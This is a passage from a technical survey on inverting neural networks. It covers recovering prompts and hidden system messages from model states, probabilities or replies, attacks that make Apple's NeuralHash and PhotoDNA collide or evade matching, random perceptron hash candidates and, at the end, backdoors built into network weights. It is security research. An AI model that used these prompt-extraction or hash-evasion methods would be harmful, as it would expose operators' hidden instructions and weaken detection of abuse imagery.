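where h is the final state after normalisation, wᵢ is a fixed vector for token i, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the equations for two tokens removes Z:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

The vocabulary has many more tokens than h has coordinates, so there are far more equations than unknowns. An attacker who knows the vectors wᵢ and has precise enough probabilities can solve for h with linear algebra.

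*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) uses the same structure to compress each list of probabilities without losing information, which lets the inversion network take in the probabilities for several generated tokens instead of one. The method's rate of exact prompt recovery was 2 to 3.5 times that of earlier methods, and in one case the rate rose from 17% to 60%. The method also worked well on system messages, the hidden instructions that a company puts before a user's text.

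An attacker who collects probabilities over several steps in effect has several final states. SipIt still does not apply, because those states belong to tokens at the end of the prompt or after it. The attacker already knows the generated tokens, and the states at earlier prompt positions remain hidden.

### Generated text

An attacker who sees only the model's replies has the least information. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who intercepts a single reply to another user's prompt from one who wants a service's system message and can collect answers to as many questions as they like.

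In 2024 Collin Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a network that infers a prompt from ordinary replies, typically about 64 of them. According to *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026), this network mainly produces prompts with the right meaning but different wording. The method in *PTP* needs one reply. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues let the target model continue from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, reversed the texts, and trained a new model on them from scratch. It predicts the previous token instead of the next one, so it can generate the prompt backwards from a reply. They then trained it briefly using 400 real prompts.

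On 100 test prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens, answered by the small chat model Qwen3-0.6B, this method had an "exact match" score of 64.8%, compared with 25.4% for the older method of Zhang and colleagues. The score is probably the average share of tokens that match, since the share of 100 prompts recovered in full would be a whole number. The older method scored slightly higher on similarity of meaning, 89 to 86 out of 100. The new method's exact match score dropped to 17% when the replies came from Llama-2 7B, which divides text into tokens differently.

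A reply often contains too little information to recover the prompt. If a chatbot answers "Yes", nobody can work out the question from that alone. But an attacker can easily find some prompt that produces the same reply, such as "Answer only with the word yes". For a longer reply, the attacker can usually ask the model to repeat the text word for word. Such a prompt is a preimage in the cryptographic sense, although it reveals nothing about what the user asked.

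Suhail and colleagues look for a natural prompt that leads to a reply similar to the given one. For one reply about competitors' pricing, their model produced seven different questions, and the third was the original. Nothing in the reply shows which question was the original. They also gave reconstructed prompts back to Qwen and compared the new replies with the old ones. The exact match score for the replies was 61.8%, slightly below the score for the prompts, which suggests that a wrongly reconstructed prompt seldom produced the same reply word for word. Finding any prompt with a given effect is still useful, because a company that wants to block a harmful reply needs to know the various prompts that could lead to it, whoever wrote them.

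### How recovery depends on what is released

The table lists the main results, from the most revealing kind of output to the least. The studies used different models and texts, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Attacker has | Attack | Inputs | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| States at all positions | Nikolaou and colleagues (SipIt) | 20 tokens, GPT-2 Small | 100% of prompts |
| States at all positions | Słowikowski and Majewski | 10 tokens, GPT-2 Small | 66.9% to 97.5% of prompts |
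| States at all positions | *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* | 32 tokens, GPT-2 Small | 94% of passages |
| States at all positions | Dong and colleagues | 4,112 tokens, Llama-3-8B | Token F1 of 86.9 |
| One text embedding | Morris and colleagues (vec2text) | 32 tokens | 92% of texts |
| One text embedding | Elaasar and Lopes | 60 to 80 characters | 6.0% to 47.4% of texts |
| Last token's state | Zhao and colleagues | 16 tokens, several models | About half of the words |
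| Last token's state | *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* | 32 tokens, GPT-2 Small | No passages, 7.8% of tokens |
| Next-token probabilities | Nazir and Finlayson | Hidden prompts, best reported gain | 60% of prompts |
| One generated reply | Suhail and colleagues | 25 to 30 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B | Exact match score of 64.8%, probably per token |

Each kind of output defines a different function of the prompt, so a model can be easy to invert from one kind of output and hard to invert from another. For the models tested, the function from a prompt to the hidden states of all its tokens is not one-way, because anyone with the weights can invert it on typical inputs in time proportional to the prompt's length.

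We don't know whether the exact input can be recovered efficiently from the last token's state alone. Nobody has published an efficient exact attack or proved that the problem is hard, and the failure of a few trained networks to recover the text is only weak evidence that it is. Cryptographers usually trust a function only after many experts have tried to break it over a long time. This problem has received much less attention, and most attacks so far were trained decoders that make a single attempt at the text.

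Even if the last state turned out to be one-way for random strings of tokens, an attacker might still recover real prompts by guessing, because they are not random. An attacker who suspects that a user asked one of 50,000 common medical questions could run the model on all of them and see which one gives the leaked state. Similarly, a good hash function does not protect a weak password, because an attacker can hash every word in a dictionary and compare the results with the leaked hash.

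## Learned image hashes and their collisions

Some companies train neural networks to hash images. A website that wants to block copies of a known image can't rely on a cryptographic hash, because resizing or compressing the file changes about half of the hash's bits. Websites instead use perceptual hashes, which are short bit strings meant to stay the same, or nearly so, as long as the image looks the same. These hashes help websites find copyrighted material and known images of child sexual abuse.

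Avalanche was a design goal of the 2007 neural hashes, but it would be a defect in a perceptual hash. Engineers compare two perceptual hashes by their normalised Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ. This distance should be near 0 for two versions of one picture and near 0.5 for unrelated pictures.

The resistance properties need adjusting too, because every picture has easy-to-find second preimages, such as a slightly brighter copy. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel therefore count a second preimage or a collision only if the two pictures look different to a person. They also require that a hash reveal nothing meaningful about its picture.

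Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH*, describe an ideal perceptual hash that gives similar pictures the same hash and all other pictures random-looking hashes. No function can fully achieve this. Suppose someone fades a photo of a face into a photo of a tree in 1,000 small steps. Each picture looks like the next, so if similar pictures always shared a hash, the face and the tree would share one too. Any hash that tells them apart must therefore change between two consecutive pictures that look identical.

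### How NeuralHash works

Apple announced NeuralHash in 2021 as a way to detect known abuse images among photos that users upload to iCloud, its storage service. After strong criticism over privacy it withdrew the plan, but the function is still on its devices. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it computes a hash:

1. Resize the picture to 360 × 360 pixels.
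2. Run it through a network with 1.8 million parameters, which outputs a vector z of 128 numbers. Apple trained the network to give similar vectors to two versions of one picture and distant vectors to different pictures.
3. Multiply z by a fixed matrix B to get 96 numbers, y = Bz.
4. Write 1 for each positive number and 0 for each of the others.

Each row of B defines a hyperplane, and the corresponding bit records which side of it z lies on. For example, with two features and the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −2), the vector z = (3, 1) gives y = (3, 1, 1) and the hash 111. The nearby vector (3, 1.6) gives y = (3, 1.6, −0.2) and the hash 110.

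A random hyperplane through the origin separates two vectors at an angle of θ degrees with probability θ/180. If the 96 hyperplanes are random and independent, two vectors 1° apart have the same hash with probability (1 − 1/180)^96, or about 59%. So small changes to a picture will often flip one or two bits of its hash.

The resized picture takes up about 3.1 million bits and the hash only 96, so collisions exist in enormous numbers.

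### Attacks by someone who has the weights

Apple could not keep the weights secret, because the network runs on users' devices. The blog Educated Guesswork reported in 2021 that someone using the name Asuhariet Ygvar had extracted the network and that Cory Cornelius had then built two images with the same hash. The blog's author found this unsurprising and did not think it really changed the situation.

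Struppek and colleagues then attacked NeuralHash systematically, using 10,000 photographs. They measured image quality by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 when the altered picture is identical to the original.

| Attacker's goal | Success rate | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Give a photo the same hash as a different picture | 90.81% | 0.96 |
| Change at least one bit of a photo's hash | 100% | 0.9999 |
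| Change at least one bit by altering only a few pixels | 98.21% | 0.9989 |
| Change more than half of the bits | 100% | 0.96 |

The first row shows that NeuralHash is not second-preimage resistant. The attackers even met the extra condition that the new picture look like a given innocent photo, although some results had visible patches of colour. However, they made the task easier by choosing, for each photo, the closest target from the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures. If hashes were random, the closest would differ from the photo's own hash in about 29 bits, compared with 48 for a target fixed in advance. Success against a fixed target might therefore be lower.

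The other rows concern evasion, which means changing a picture's hash while keeping the picture's appearance. Ordinary edits also changed the hash. Moderate compression changed about 2% of the bits, a one-degree rotation changed more than 5%, and larger geometric changes altered around 30%.

The hash also leaks information about the picture. Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a picture's category from its 96-bit hash alone. With 1,000 categories, it was right 4.3% of the time, against 0.1% for random guessing. For pictures of websites, it was right 52% of the time. Some leakage is unavoidable if similar pictures get similar hashes, because anyone who has a hash can look for its nearest neighbours in a labelled collection.

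### Approximate linearity

Bhatia and Meng asked how much an attacker could do without the weights, by submitting pictures and reading the hashes. They blended pairs of pictures,

I(α) = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂

and compared the blend's hash with those of x₁ and x₂ as α went from 0 to 1. With an ideal hash, a half-and-half blend would match each original in only about half of its bits, as unrelated pictures do. Instead, the similarity changed steadily with α, in roughly straight lines. The pattern held on average over a large set of pairs.

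This is what would happen if the 96 numbers in y depended linearly on the picture. Each number would move in a straight line from its value for x₂ to its value for x₁. A number that goes from −3 to +1 crosses zero at α = 0.75, and its bit flips only there. About half of the bits differ between two unrelated pictures, and their crossing points are spread along the blend, so the similarity falls gradually. Bhatia and Meng call NeuralHash approximately linear for this reason, but they measured only the signs of y, and numbers that moved along gentle curves would produce much the same graph.

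The steady change makes hashes predictable. When the attacker mixed a little of one picture into another, evasion succeeded for all 10,000 pairs tested, with an average SSIM of 0.981. In one example, a picture of a petrol pump with 5% of a cassette player mixed in looked unchanged but had a different hash.

An attacker can also get close to a chosen hash by blending many pictures. Bhatia and Meng searched among blends of 250 pictures for 150 target hashes. They found no exact collision, but the best blends matched the target in roughly 77 of the 96 bits, about six standard deviations better than chance. The search tried only about 1,100 blends per target. The best of 1,100 random hashes would match in about 63 bits, and matching 77 by chance would take around a billion.

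Finally, they guessed which of ten categories a picture belonged to by expressing its hash as a mixture of known hashes. Accuracy was well above the 10% expected from chance, especially for pictures with a clear subject and little clutter.

### Adding a cryptographic hash at the end

Bhatia and Meng propose applying SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, to the 96-bit NeuralHash. Two pictures with the same NeuralHash still get the same result, but NeuralHashes that differ by a single bit now produce unrelated results. In their tests, the straight lines disappeared, the search for near-collisions became much less effective, and the classifier's accuracy fell to about 10%.

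The fix does not prevent evasion, as Bhatia and Meng acknowledge. It may even make evasion easier, because a website can no longer treat hashes that differ in a few bits as matches. Changing one bit of the hash is then enough to avoid a match, and Struppek and colleagues could do that for every photo.

Exact NeuralHash collisions also remain after SHA-256 is applied, since SHA-256 gives equal outputs for equal inputs. Someone who has the weights and a copy of the target picture can compute its 96-bit NeuralHash and attack NeuralHash directly.

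Putting the 96-bit image hashes through SHA-256 protects a list of them from an attacker who has no idea what the pictures show. But, as with weak passwords, an attacker can hash likely pictures and look for matches in the list. Different pictures would almost never match if the 96 bits were random, but the hashes of actual photographs are less random.

### Collisions between ordinary photographs

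With a random 96-bit hash, the first collision would come after about 2^48 pictures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 unmodified photos of celebrities' faces with NeuralHash and found 12 collisions between different-looking pictures, the first after about 70,000 pictures. When they heavily blurred the photos, they found 270 collisions, the first after about 3,100 pictures. They found none in an equally large set of pictures without people.

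The difference comes from the bits. For pictures without people, every bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside this range. If bit i is 1 with probability pᵢ and the bits are independent, two hashes are equal with probability

∏ (pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)²)

For the measured values, this would reduce the number of pictures needed for a first collision only to about 2^43.5. The rest of the gap must come from dependence between bits, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also observed. All faces have much the same layout, so features that distinguish a face from a tree do little to tell two faces apart.

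The photos form about 20 billion pairs, so 12 collisions amount to one per 1.6 billion pairs, roughly the rate expected from a random 31-bit hash. This collision rate also weakens the SHA-256 fix, because trying a few billion face photos could be enough to find the 96-bit values behind many of the SHA-256 outputs.

Apple had said that its full system had less than a one in a trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging a given account. The collisions do not directly refute this, since Apple's engineers said an account would need around 30 matches to be flagged. At the measured rate, a user with 10,000 portraits would have about six false matches against a database of a million faces. But a person's photos often show the same few people, so false matches could cluster, which makes the risk hard to calculate.

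NeuralHash also missed many matches. The collection contained at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, and about 65% of them did not produce equal hashes. Some were only very similar poses, and a system that accepted near matches would catch more. Apple reproduced all of the NeuralHash results. A newer version of the network, which reached Macs around the end of 2023, also produced 12 collisions on the unblurred faces.

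Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their exact collisions between unmodified pictures as the first for NeuralHash, but Roboflow, a computer-vision company, had published some from the ImageNet photo collection in 2021. Roboflow judged the rate of false matches on ImageNet plausibly similar to the rate Apple had found in its tests. NeuralHash may therefore perform roughly as Apple described on varied pictures but much worse on faces.

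### Reconstructing a picture from its hash

Hash inversion means producing an approximate copy of a picture from its hash alone. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 1,000 celebrity portraits to invert NeuralHash and three hand-designed functions: Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Facebook's PDQ and the simpler aHash. The reconstructions often showed the right hair colour, hair length and face shape.

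Hawkes and colleagues measured the resemblance by hashing each reconstruction and its original and counting the matching bits. Two random bit strings match in half of their bits on average, so a 50% match is no better than chance, although they write that even this means half of the image's features are right. The reconstructions made from PDQ hashes matched the original hash in only 54.8% of bits on average, so they were far from being preimages. The figure was 72.6% for NeuralHash and 96.4% for aHash.

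Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. Their network for reconstructing images from hashes had some success with handwritten digits and faces, mainly from PhotoDNA hashes, but the reconstructed faces were not recognisable as the people in the photos. The network recovered nothing meaningful on a varied set of pictures.

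The two results are compatible. A short hash cannot hold a whole portrait, so the network has to supply most of the face from what it learned in training. That works only if the attacker knows what kind of picture to expect. Hawkes and colleagues were concerned with Take It Down, where the attacker does know. This service of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children lets people submit PDQ hashes of intimate pictures taken of them as minors, and tells them that nobody can recreate the pictures from the hashes. Hawkes and colleagues recommend cryptographic protocols that would reveal a hash to a website only if the website already has a matching picture.

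### Comparison with hand-designed hashes

Hand-designed perceptual hashes have many of the same weaknesses. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) derived a formula that matched PhotoDNA's outputs on a large set of test images. The formula is piecewise linear and uses only the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so changing a pixel from (200, 50, 50) to (50, 50, 200) turns it from red to blue without affecting the hash. They used it to produce exact collisions and second preimages in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or near 100%. They could also recover the rough shapes in a picture from its hash. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version now in use.

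A PhotoDNA hash has 1,152 bits, and websites accept near matches. On the same celebrity photos, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one false match at a strict threshold and 32 at a looser one. At the looser threshold, PhotoDNA performed like a random hash of about 29 bits, slightly worse than NeuralHash. It missed 24.1% of the near-duplicates at the strict threshold and 17.8% at the looser one.

The usual figure for PhotoDNA's false match rate is 1 in 50 billion, though Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no explanation of how it was derived. One false match among 20 billion pairs is not far from that if the figure refers to a single comparison between two pictures. But a website compares each upload with a whole database. At a rate of 1 in 20 billion comparisons, a database of a million faces would give one false match per 20,000 uploaded faces.

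Madden and colleagues also tested attackers who can only submit pictures and read hashes. They allowed at most 5,000 queries per picture and limited the visible distortion. None of these attacks brought a picture's hash within 10% of a chosen target for any of the three functions. Changing at least 30% of a hash's bits was sometimes easy, as the table shows.

| | NeuralHash | PhotoDNA | PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
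| Design | Learned | By hand | By hand |
| Hash length | 96 bits | 1,152 bits | 256 bits |
| Best evasion rate without the weights or formula (Madden and colleagues) | 28% | 92% | 1% |
| SSIM of faces reconstructed from hashes (Madden and colleagues) | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

Madden and colleagues conclude that all three functions are notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with the 92% for PhotoDNA. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye had earlier found that such systems do not withstand evasion. According to Madden and colleagues, that attack succeeded against PDQ 73% of the time under a similar distortion limit, but with up to 8 million queries. A website can refuse to answer that many, but they take little computation if the function runs on the user's own device. Cryptographers would not consider a function secure just because an attack needs 8 million (about 2^23) queries. Methods have developed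 since 2024. Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, use a language model to evolve programs that steer a picture towards a chosen hash.

Of the hashes in the table, the learned one revealed the least about faces, possibly because it is also the shortest. Hawkes and colleagues suggest another reason, that its bits do not correspond to positions in the picture. Nobody has compared learned and hand-designed hashes of equal length in these tests, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

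### Making evasion harder

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tried to protect eight existing learned hashes without retraining them. To compare two pictures, their system adds random noise to both many times and takes a majority vote on whether they match. It also alters each picture slightly before publication to move its hash away from the matching boundary. Against attackers who knew the weights and the defence, the evasion rate fell from 98.6% to 11.8% on average, and from 100% to 20.6% for NeuralHash.

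The system also comes with a proof that no change with a Euclidean length below about 0.3 can turn a match into a non-match. The weakest attack in the experiments was allowed changes of up to 40, so the proof does not cover most of the measured protection. The defence also requires someone to alter the picture before it is published, so it offers less protection for pictures already in circulation.

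Making a hash more robust can also weaken its collision resistance. One of the eight hashes, a variant of PDQ that its designers had trained to resist evasion, had an evasion rate of 0% with the defence in place, but it matched 100% of the unrelated pairs in the test with or without the defence.

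## Random networks in which collisions appear hard to find

An attacker who has NeuralHash's weights can easily make its hashes collide. Collisions appear to be much harder to find in some simpler networks built from random numbers. The evidence for the square-wave perceptron is the arrangement of its collisions and the failure of a few attacks. For networks with a random first layer and integer inputs, collisions are provably hard to find if a standard assumption about lattices holds.

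### The square-wave perceptron

A perceptron is a single neuron that outputs a label, +1 or −1. In the version that Benedetti and colleagues studied, each of the N weights is also +1 or −1. There are P data points, each a list of N random numbers, and they form the rows of a matrix A. With the data fixed, the function takes a weight vector x and returns P labels:

f(x) = φ(Ax/√N)

Dividing by √N gives each total the spread of a standard Gaussian number.

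The activation φ is a square wave that is +1 for totals between 0 and δ, −1 between δ and 2δ, +1 between 2δ and 3δ, and so on in both directions. For example, if δ = 0.3, a total of 0.5 gives −1 and a total of 0.7 gives +1. A smaller δ makes the labels more sensitive to the weights.

The results also apply to a layer of P neurons with random weights A and N binary inputs x, because the same formula describes it. The ratio α = P/N measures compression. When α is below 1, the function has fewer output bits than input bits, as a hash function must.

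### Counting the collisions

Two unrelated weight vectors give a data point the same label half the time. If δ is small, this is also true of vectors that differ in only a modest share of places, because the wave changes sign so often. There are 2^N weight vectors, and each has about 2^(hN) partners that differ from it in a share s of places, where

h = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

Each pair agrees on all P labels with probability 2^(−P), so the expected number of collisions is about

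2^(N + hN − P)

This falls below one when α exceeds 1 + h. If s is 20%, h is about 0.72, so almost no matrix has such collisions once α is above 1.72. Benedetti and colleagues got the same threshold with a more refined method from statistical physics, and the results of exhaustive searches of networks with 14 to 24 weights closely matched it.

A compressing network has many collisions. With 1,000 weights and 800 data points, there should be around 2^920 collisions between two weight vectors that differ in 20% of their entries. But a random pair collides with probability 2^(−800), and even a birthday search would take about 2^400 evaluations.

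### The overlap gap

Benedetti and colleagues studied how the collisions are arranged, looking for signs that they are hard to find. The overlap of two weight vectors is the share of places where they agree minus the share where they differ, so vectors that differ in 20% of places have an overlap of 0.6. To compare one collision (x, y) with another (x′, y′), the researchers average the overlap of x with x′ and the overlap of y with y′.

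The function has an overlap gap if, for some range of overlaps, no set of m collisions has all its pairwise overlaps in that range. In the simplest case, m = 2, any two collisions are either very similar or very different.

A gap prevents stable algorithms, whose answers change only slightly when the data change slightly, from reliably finding collisions. Suppose a stable algorithm finds a collision for the matrix A. We replace A little by little with fresh random numbers and run the algorithm again after each change. The final matrix is independent of A, so its answer should be very different from the original one. Because the answer changed in small steps, it must at some stage have had an intermediate overlap with the original, which the gap rules out. The algorithm must therefore have failed on at least one of the matrices. For larger m, the proof compares several answers at once.

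Strictly, this argument requires a gap between collisions of different matrices. Benedetti and colleagues calculated the gap for a single matrix, but they cite earlier work on a similar perceptron in which both gaps begin at the same α.

In their example, δ is 0.3, the two vectors in each collision have an overlap of 0.6, and m is 5. The gap begins at α = 0.7. Between 0.7 and 1.72, the number of such collisions is exponential in N, but Benedetti and colleagues conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find one. A hash function can use the values of α in this range that are below 1.

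The gap begins earlier for larger m. As δ shrinks towards zero, they find that it begins at

α = (1 + h) / log₂(1 + m)

For vectors that differ in 20% of places, this gives 1.09 for m = 2, 0.67 for m = 5 and 0.26 for m = 100. The gap can therefore cover any fixed compression ratio if the wave oscillates fast enough. These values come from an averaging argument, which can overestimate where the gap starts but not underestimate it. For m above 2, the calculation also assumes that a symmetric arrangement of the collisions dominates the count. Benedetti and colleagues did not prove this.

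### Nearby collisions

For any fixed δ, the gap argument fails for collisions between nearly identical weight vectors. Flipping one weight shifts each total by an amount of order 1/√N, which is usually too small to move the total across a switching point of the wave. With 10,000 weights, 5,000 data points and δ = 0.6, flipping one weight changes about 130 labels on average.

An attacker who starts from a typical vector has almost no chance of finding a collision by flipping one weight, or any small fixed number of weights. But a tiny fraction of the 2^N possible starting vectors do have a colliding vector that close, and an attacker who can choose both vectors might find a way to construct such a pair.

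Benedetti and colleagues prevent this with an error-correcting code, which turns each message into a longer codeword so that any two codewords differ in many places. The hash function encodes the message and uses the codeword as the weight vector. Different messages therefore always give weight vectors that are far enough apart for the gap argument to apply.

The code lengthens the input, so the perceptron has to remove more bits than the code adds. Suppose the codewords have 10,000 bits and differ from one another in at least 1% of places. By a standard bound, a suitable code exists for messages of about 9,190 bits. For small δ and m = 5, the gap covers all the remaining distances once α is above 0.77. With 8,000 data points, α is 0.8, and the whole function turns about 9,190 bits into 8,000. This modest compression is enough to make the function a candidate collision-resistant hash.

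### Attacks on the perceptron

Benedetti and colleagues also tried an attack called reinforced approximate message passing. It starts from the labels produced by a random weight vector and searches for another vector that produces the same labels. It keeps an estimate between −1 and 1 for each weight, updates all the estimates to fit the labels better, and gradually pushes them towards −1 or +1.

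With δ = 0.6 and up to 32,000 weights, the attack worked only when α was below about 0.15. Its running time grows roughly as N^(2+b), with

b ≈ 0.03 / (0.15 − α)

The exponent is about 2.6 at α = 0.10 and about 5 at α = 0.14. The vectors that were found matched the original in about half of their positions, so they were no closer to it than random vectors.

For the same δ, the collision gap at this distance begins at about 0.9, far above 0.15, where the attack failed. Part of the reason is that the attack fixes one of the two vectors in advance, which makes it a second-preimage attack, and the gap for second preimages begins at about 0.25. An attacker who chose both vectors would have more freedom, but this experiment does not show how much that would help.

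### Finding preimages

In *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) study how hard it is to find weights that produce a given list of labels. If the labels are random and δ is small, solutions exist for α up to about 1.

The gap here follows from a counting argument. There are only slightly more than 2^N groups of m different weight vectors that are all close together, because one member nearly determines the others. But if δ is small enough, the members' labels are independent, so the probability that all m produce the required P labels is only 2^(−mP). Once mP exceeds N, a group whose members all produce those labels is unlikely to exist. The gap therefore begins at α = 1/m, and since m can be as large as we like, it covers every α above zero in the limit of small δ.

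Benedetti and colleagues get the same limit when the labels come from a hidden weight vector, as they do in the definition of preimage resistance. With an ordinary sign function in place of the square wave, the gap in this problem begins only at about α = 1.15. A compressing layer with the sign function always has a smaller α, so the gap is no reason to think such a layer is hard to invert.

With enough labels, only the hidden weights fit, and the task is to recover them. For the sign function, message passing succeeds when α is above about 1.49. The labels give it a starting direction, because the average of the inputs labelled +1 points slightly towards the hidden weights.

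An activation with three switching points can remove this clue. It outputs +1 if the total is above γ or between −γ and 0, and −1 otherwise. When γ = √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18, the contributions to the average cancel exactly. Correlations between pairs of coordinates in the data are also uninformative. Benedetti and colleagues calculate that message passing then does no better than guessing for any fixed α, even when the labels determine the weights. Each label gives only one bit, whereas Lei and colleagues could invert random ReLU layers because those layers give exact linear equations.

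### Algorithms that a gap does not rule out

An overlap gap is evidence of hardness, but not proof. Linear systems are the standard counterexample. Equations that fix the parity (odd or even) of various groups of bits can also have solutions separated by a gap, but Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. Elimination is not a stable algorithm, since changing one equation can change the whole solution.

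The square wave makes the perceptron nonlinear, so elimination does not apply directly. But the function resembles one that the computer scientist Miklós Ajtai introduced in 1996:

f(x) = Ax mod q

Here A contains random integers and x contains bits. For suitable sizes, finding collisions in Ajtai's function is provably as hard as certain lattice problems in the worst case. Benedetti and colleagues compare their function to a version that outputs one bit of each number instead of the whole number, and note that the corresponding change to Ajtai's function would make it insecure against the best lattice algorithms. Those algorithms exploit algebraic structure, as elimination does, and are not among the two kinds of attack that Benedetti and colleagues analysed.

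They have a partial answer to this concern. Lattice methods use the regular repetition of the remainder mod q, but the gap does not depend on repetition, since it also appears for a wave with only 11 switching points between −2.5 and 2.5 that stays constant outside this range. Collisions are somewhat easier to find in this version, but with a suitable code it still gives a candidate hash function. An attack that needs the wave to repeat forever would not work on it.

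The gap does predict the difficulty well in a related problem, the symmetric perceptron, where the task is to find weights that keep every total between −κ and κ. For small κ, the best known efficient algorithm works up to α of order κ², and the gap begins at nearly the same α, of order κ² log(1/κ). *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) proves that no efficient algorithm can do much better if approximating shortest vectors in lattices is hard in the worst case. Nobody has proved a similar theorem for the square-wave perceptron.

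### A random first layer with integer inputs

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, build on the hardness of the symmetric perceptron to get a result about deeper networks. They consider networks of the form M(x) = g(Ax) that meet three conditions:

- A is an m × n matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, with m smaller than n, and training never changes it.
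- The inputs are integers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.
- The remaining layers, g, are bi-Lipschitz. This means that for some positive constants c and C, every u and v satisfy

c‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ C‖u − v‖

Engineers sometimes use a random first layer like A to shrink data, because it roughly preserves the distances between data points. The constant c ensures that the later layers do not merge vectors that A has kept apart. Leaky ReLU layers satisfy this condition if their weight matrices do not compress or nearly flatten any direction. Ordinary ReLU layers do not satisfy it, because they can merge different vectors.

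Exact collisions have probability zero in such a network, for much the same reason as in the injectivity theorem for language models. Near-collisions exist, but two different integer inputs are at least 1 apart, so an attacker cannot create one by making a tiny change to an input. Bogdanov and colleagues call these pairs invariance-based adversarial examples, because the input changes a lot while the output hardly changes. In the more familiar sensitivity-based examples, a small change to the input has a large effect on the output.

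Two inputs x and x′ nearly collide in the first layer if Az is close to zero for z = x − x′. If the entries of z could be any real numbers, elimination would find an exact solution. When they must be integers, the problem is difficult even for a single neuron. For the weights (0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2), the vector z = (1, −1, −1, 1) works, because 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0. In general, the attacker has to split a neuron's n weights into two groups with nearly equal sums. There is usually a split with a difference of around 2^(−n), but for large n, known efficient algorithms only find splits with much larger differences.

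For m neurons, let κ be the largest entry of Az divided by √n, where √n is the typical size of an entry when z is random. The table leaves out constant factors.

| | κ in general | κ for n = 10,000 and m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest value that some z of +1s and −1s achieves | 2^(−n/m) | 10^(−30) |
| Best known efficient algorithm | √(m/n) | 0.1 |
| Finding z is hard, given the lattice assumption | Slightly below 1/√n | Slightly below 0.01 |

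So attackers can reach about 0.1, values below about 0.01 should be out of reach, and near-collisions exist all the way down to 10^(−30).

### The lattice assumption

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Finding its shortest nonzero vector, even approximately, seems to be hard for large lattices, and cryptographers have studied the problem intensively. Bogdanov and colleagues base the last row of the table on two earlier papers, one by Vafa and Vaikuntanathan and the other titled *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025). These papers show that anyone who could find such a z for typical Gaussian matrices could also solve the hardest cases of lattice problems. Finding z is therefore hard on average if lattice problems are hard in the worst case, a guarantee that the NP-hardness proofs for ReLU networks do not provide.

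The step from the first layer to the whole network is short. Suppose an efficient algorithm finds near-collisions in M. Someone who receives a random matrix A and wants a suitable z can then do the following:

1. Train the later layers g on top of A in the usual way.
2. Run the algorithm on the finished network to get two inputs x and x′ with ‖M(x) − M(x′)‖ ≤ ε.
3. Return z = x − x′.

Since g shrinks distances by at most the factor c, ‖Az‖ is at most ε/c. If ε is small enough, z breaks the lattice assumption. The theorem holds for any training data and any efficient training method that keeps g bi-Lipschitz, so it covers networks in which gradient descent sets every layer except the first.

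In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that unreleased Claude models had helped to find. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that one of them gives a quantum algorithm that is faster than earlier methods for very large problems on structured lattices. Structured lattices come from matrices with a repeating pattern, such as blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above, which saves storage and computing time.

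The algorithm does not seem to affect the assumption behind the theorem, because the entries of A are independent and have no such pattern. A worst-case assumption about general lattices can also hold when there are fast algorithms for special kinds of lattice, because it only requires that some lattices are hard. Anthropic said that the other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports no improvement in attacks by conventional computers on mainstream lattice systems.

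The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers that assessed the papers, thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements to the quantum attack. If the attack were extended to unstructured lattices, it could matter for these networks, but only if the attacker had a very large quantum computer.

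### A near-collision that only the trainer knows

Nobody can efficiently find a good z for a given A, but the person who creates the network can choose z first and then draw a matrix to fit it. Bogdanov and colleagues pick each entry of z at random from +1 and −1. For each row of the matrix, they in effect draw an ordinary Gaussian vector r and a tiny target b, and use

a = r − ((r·z − b)/n) z

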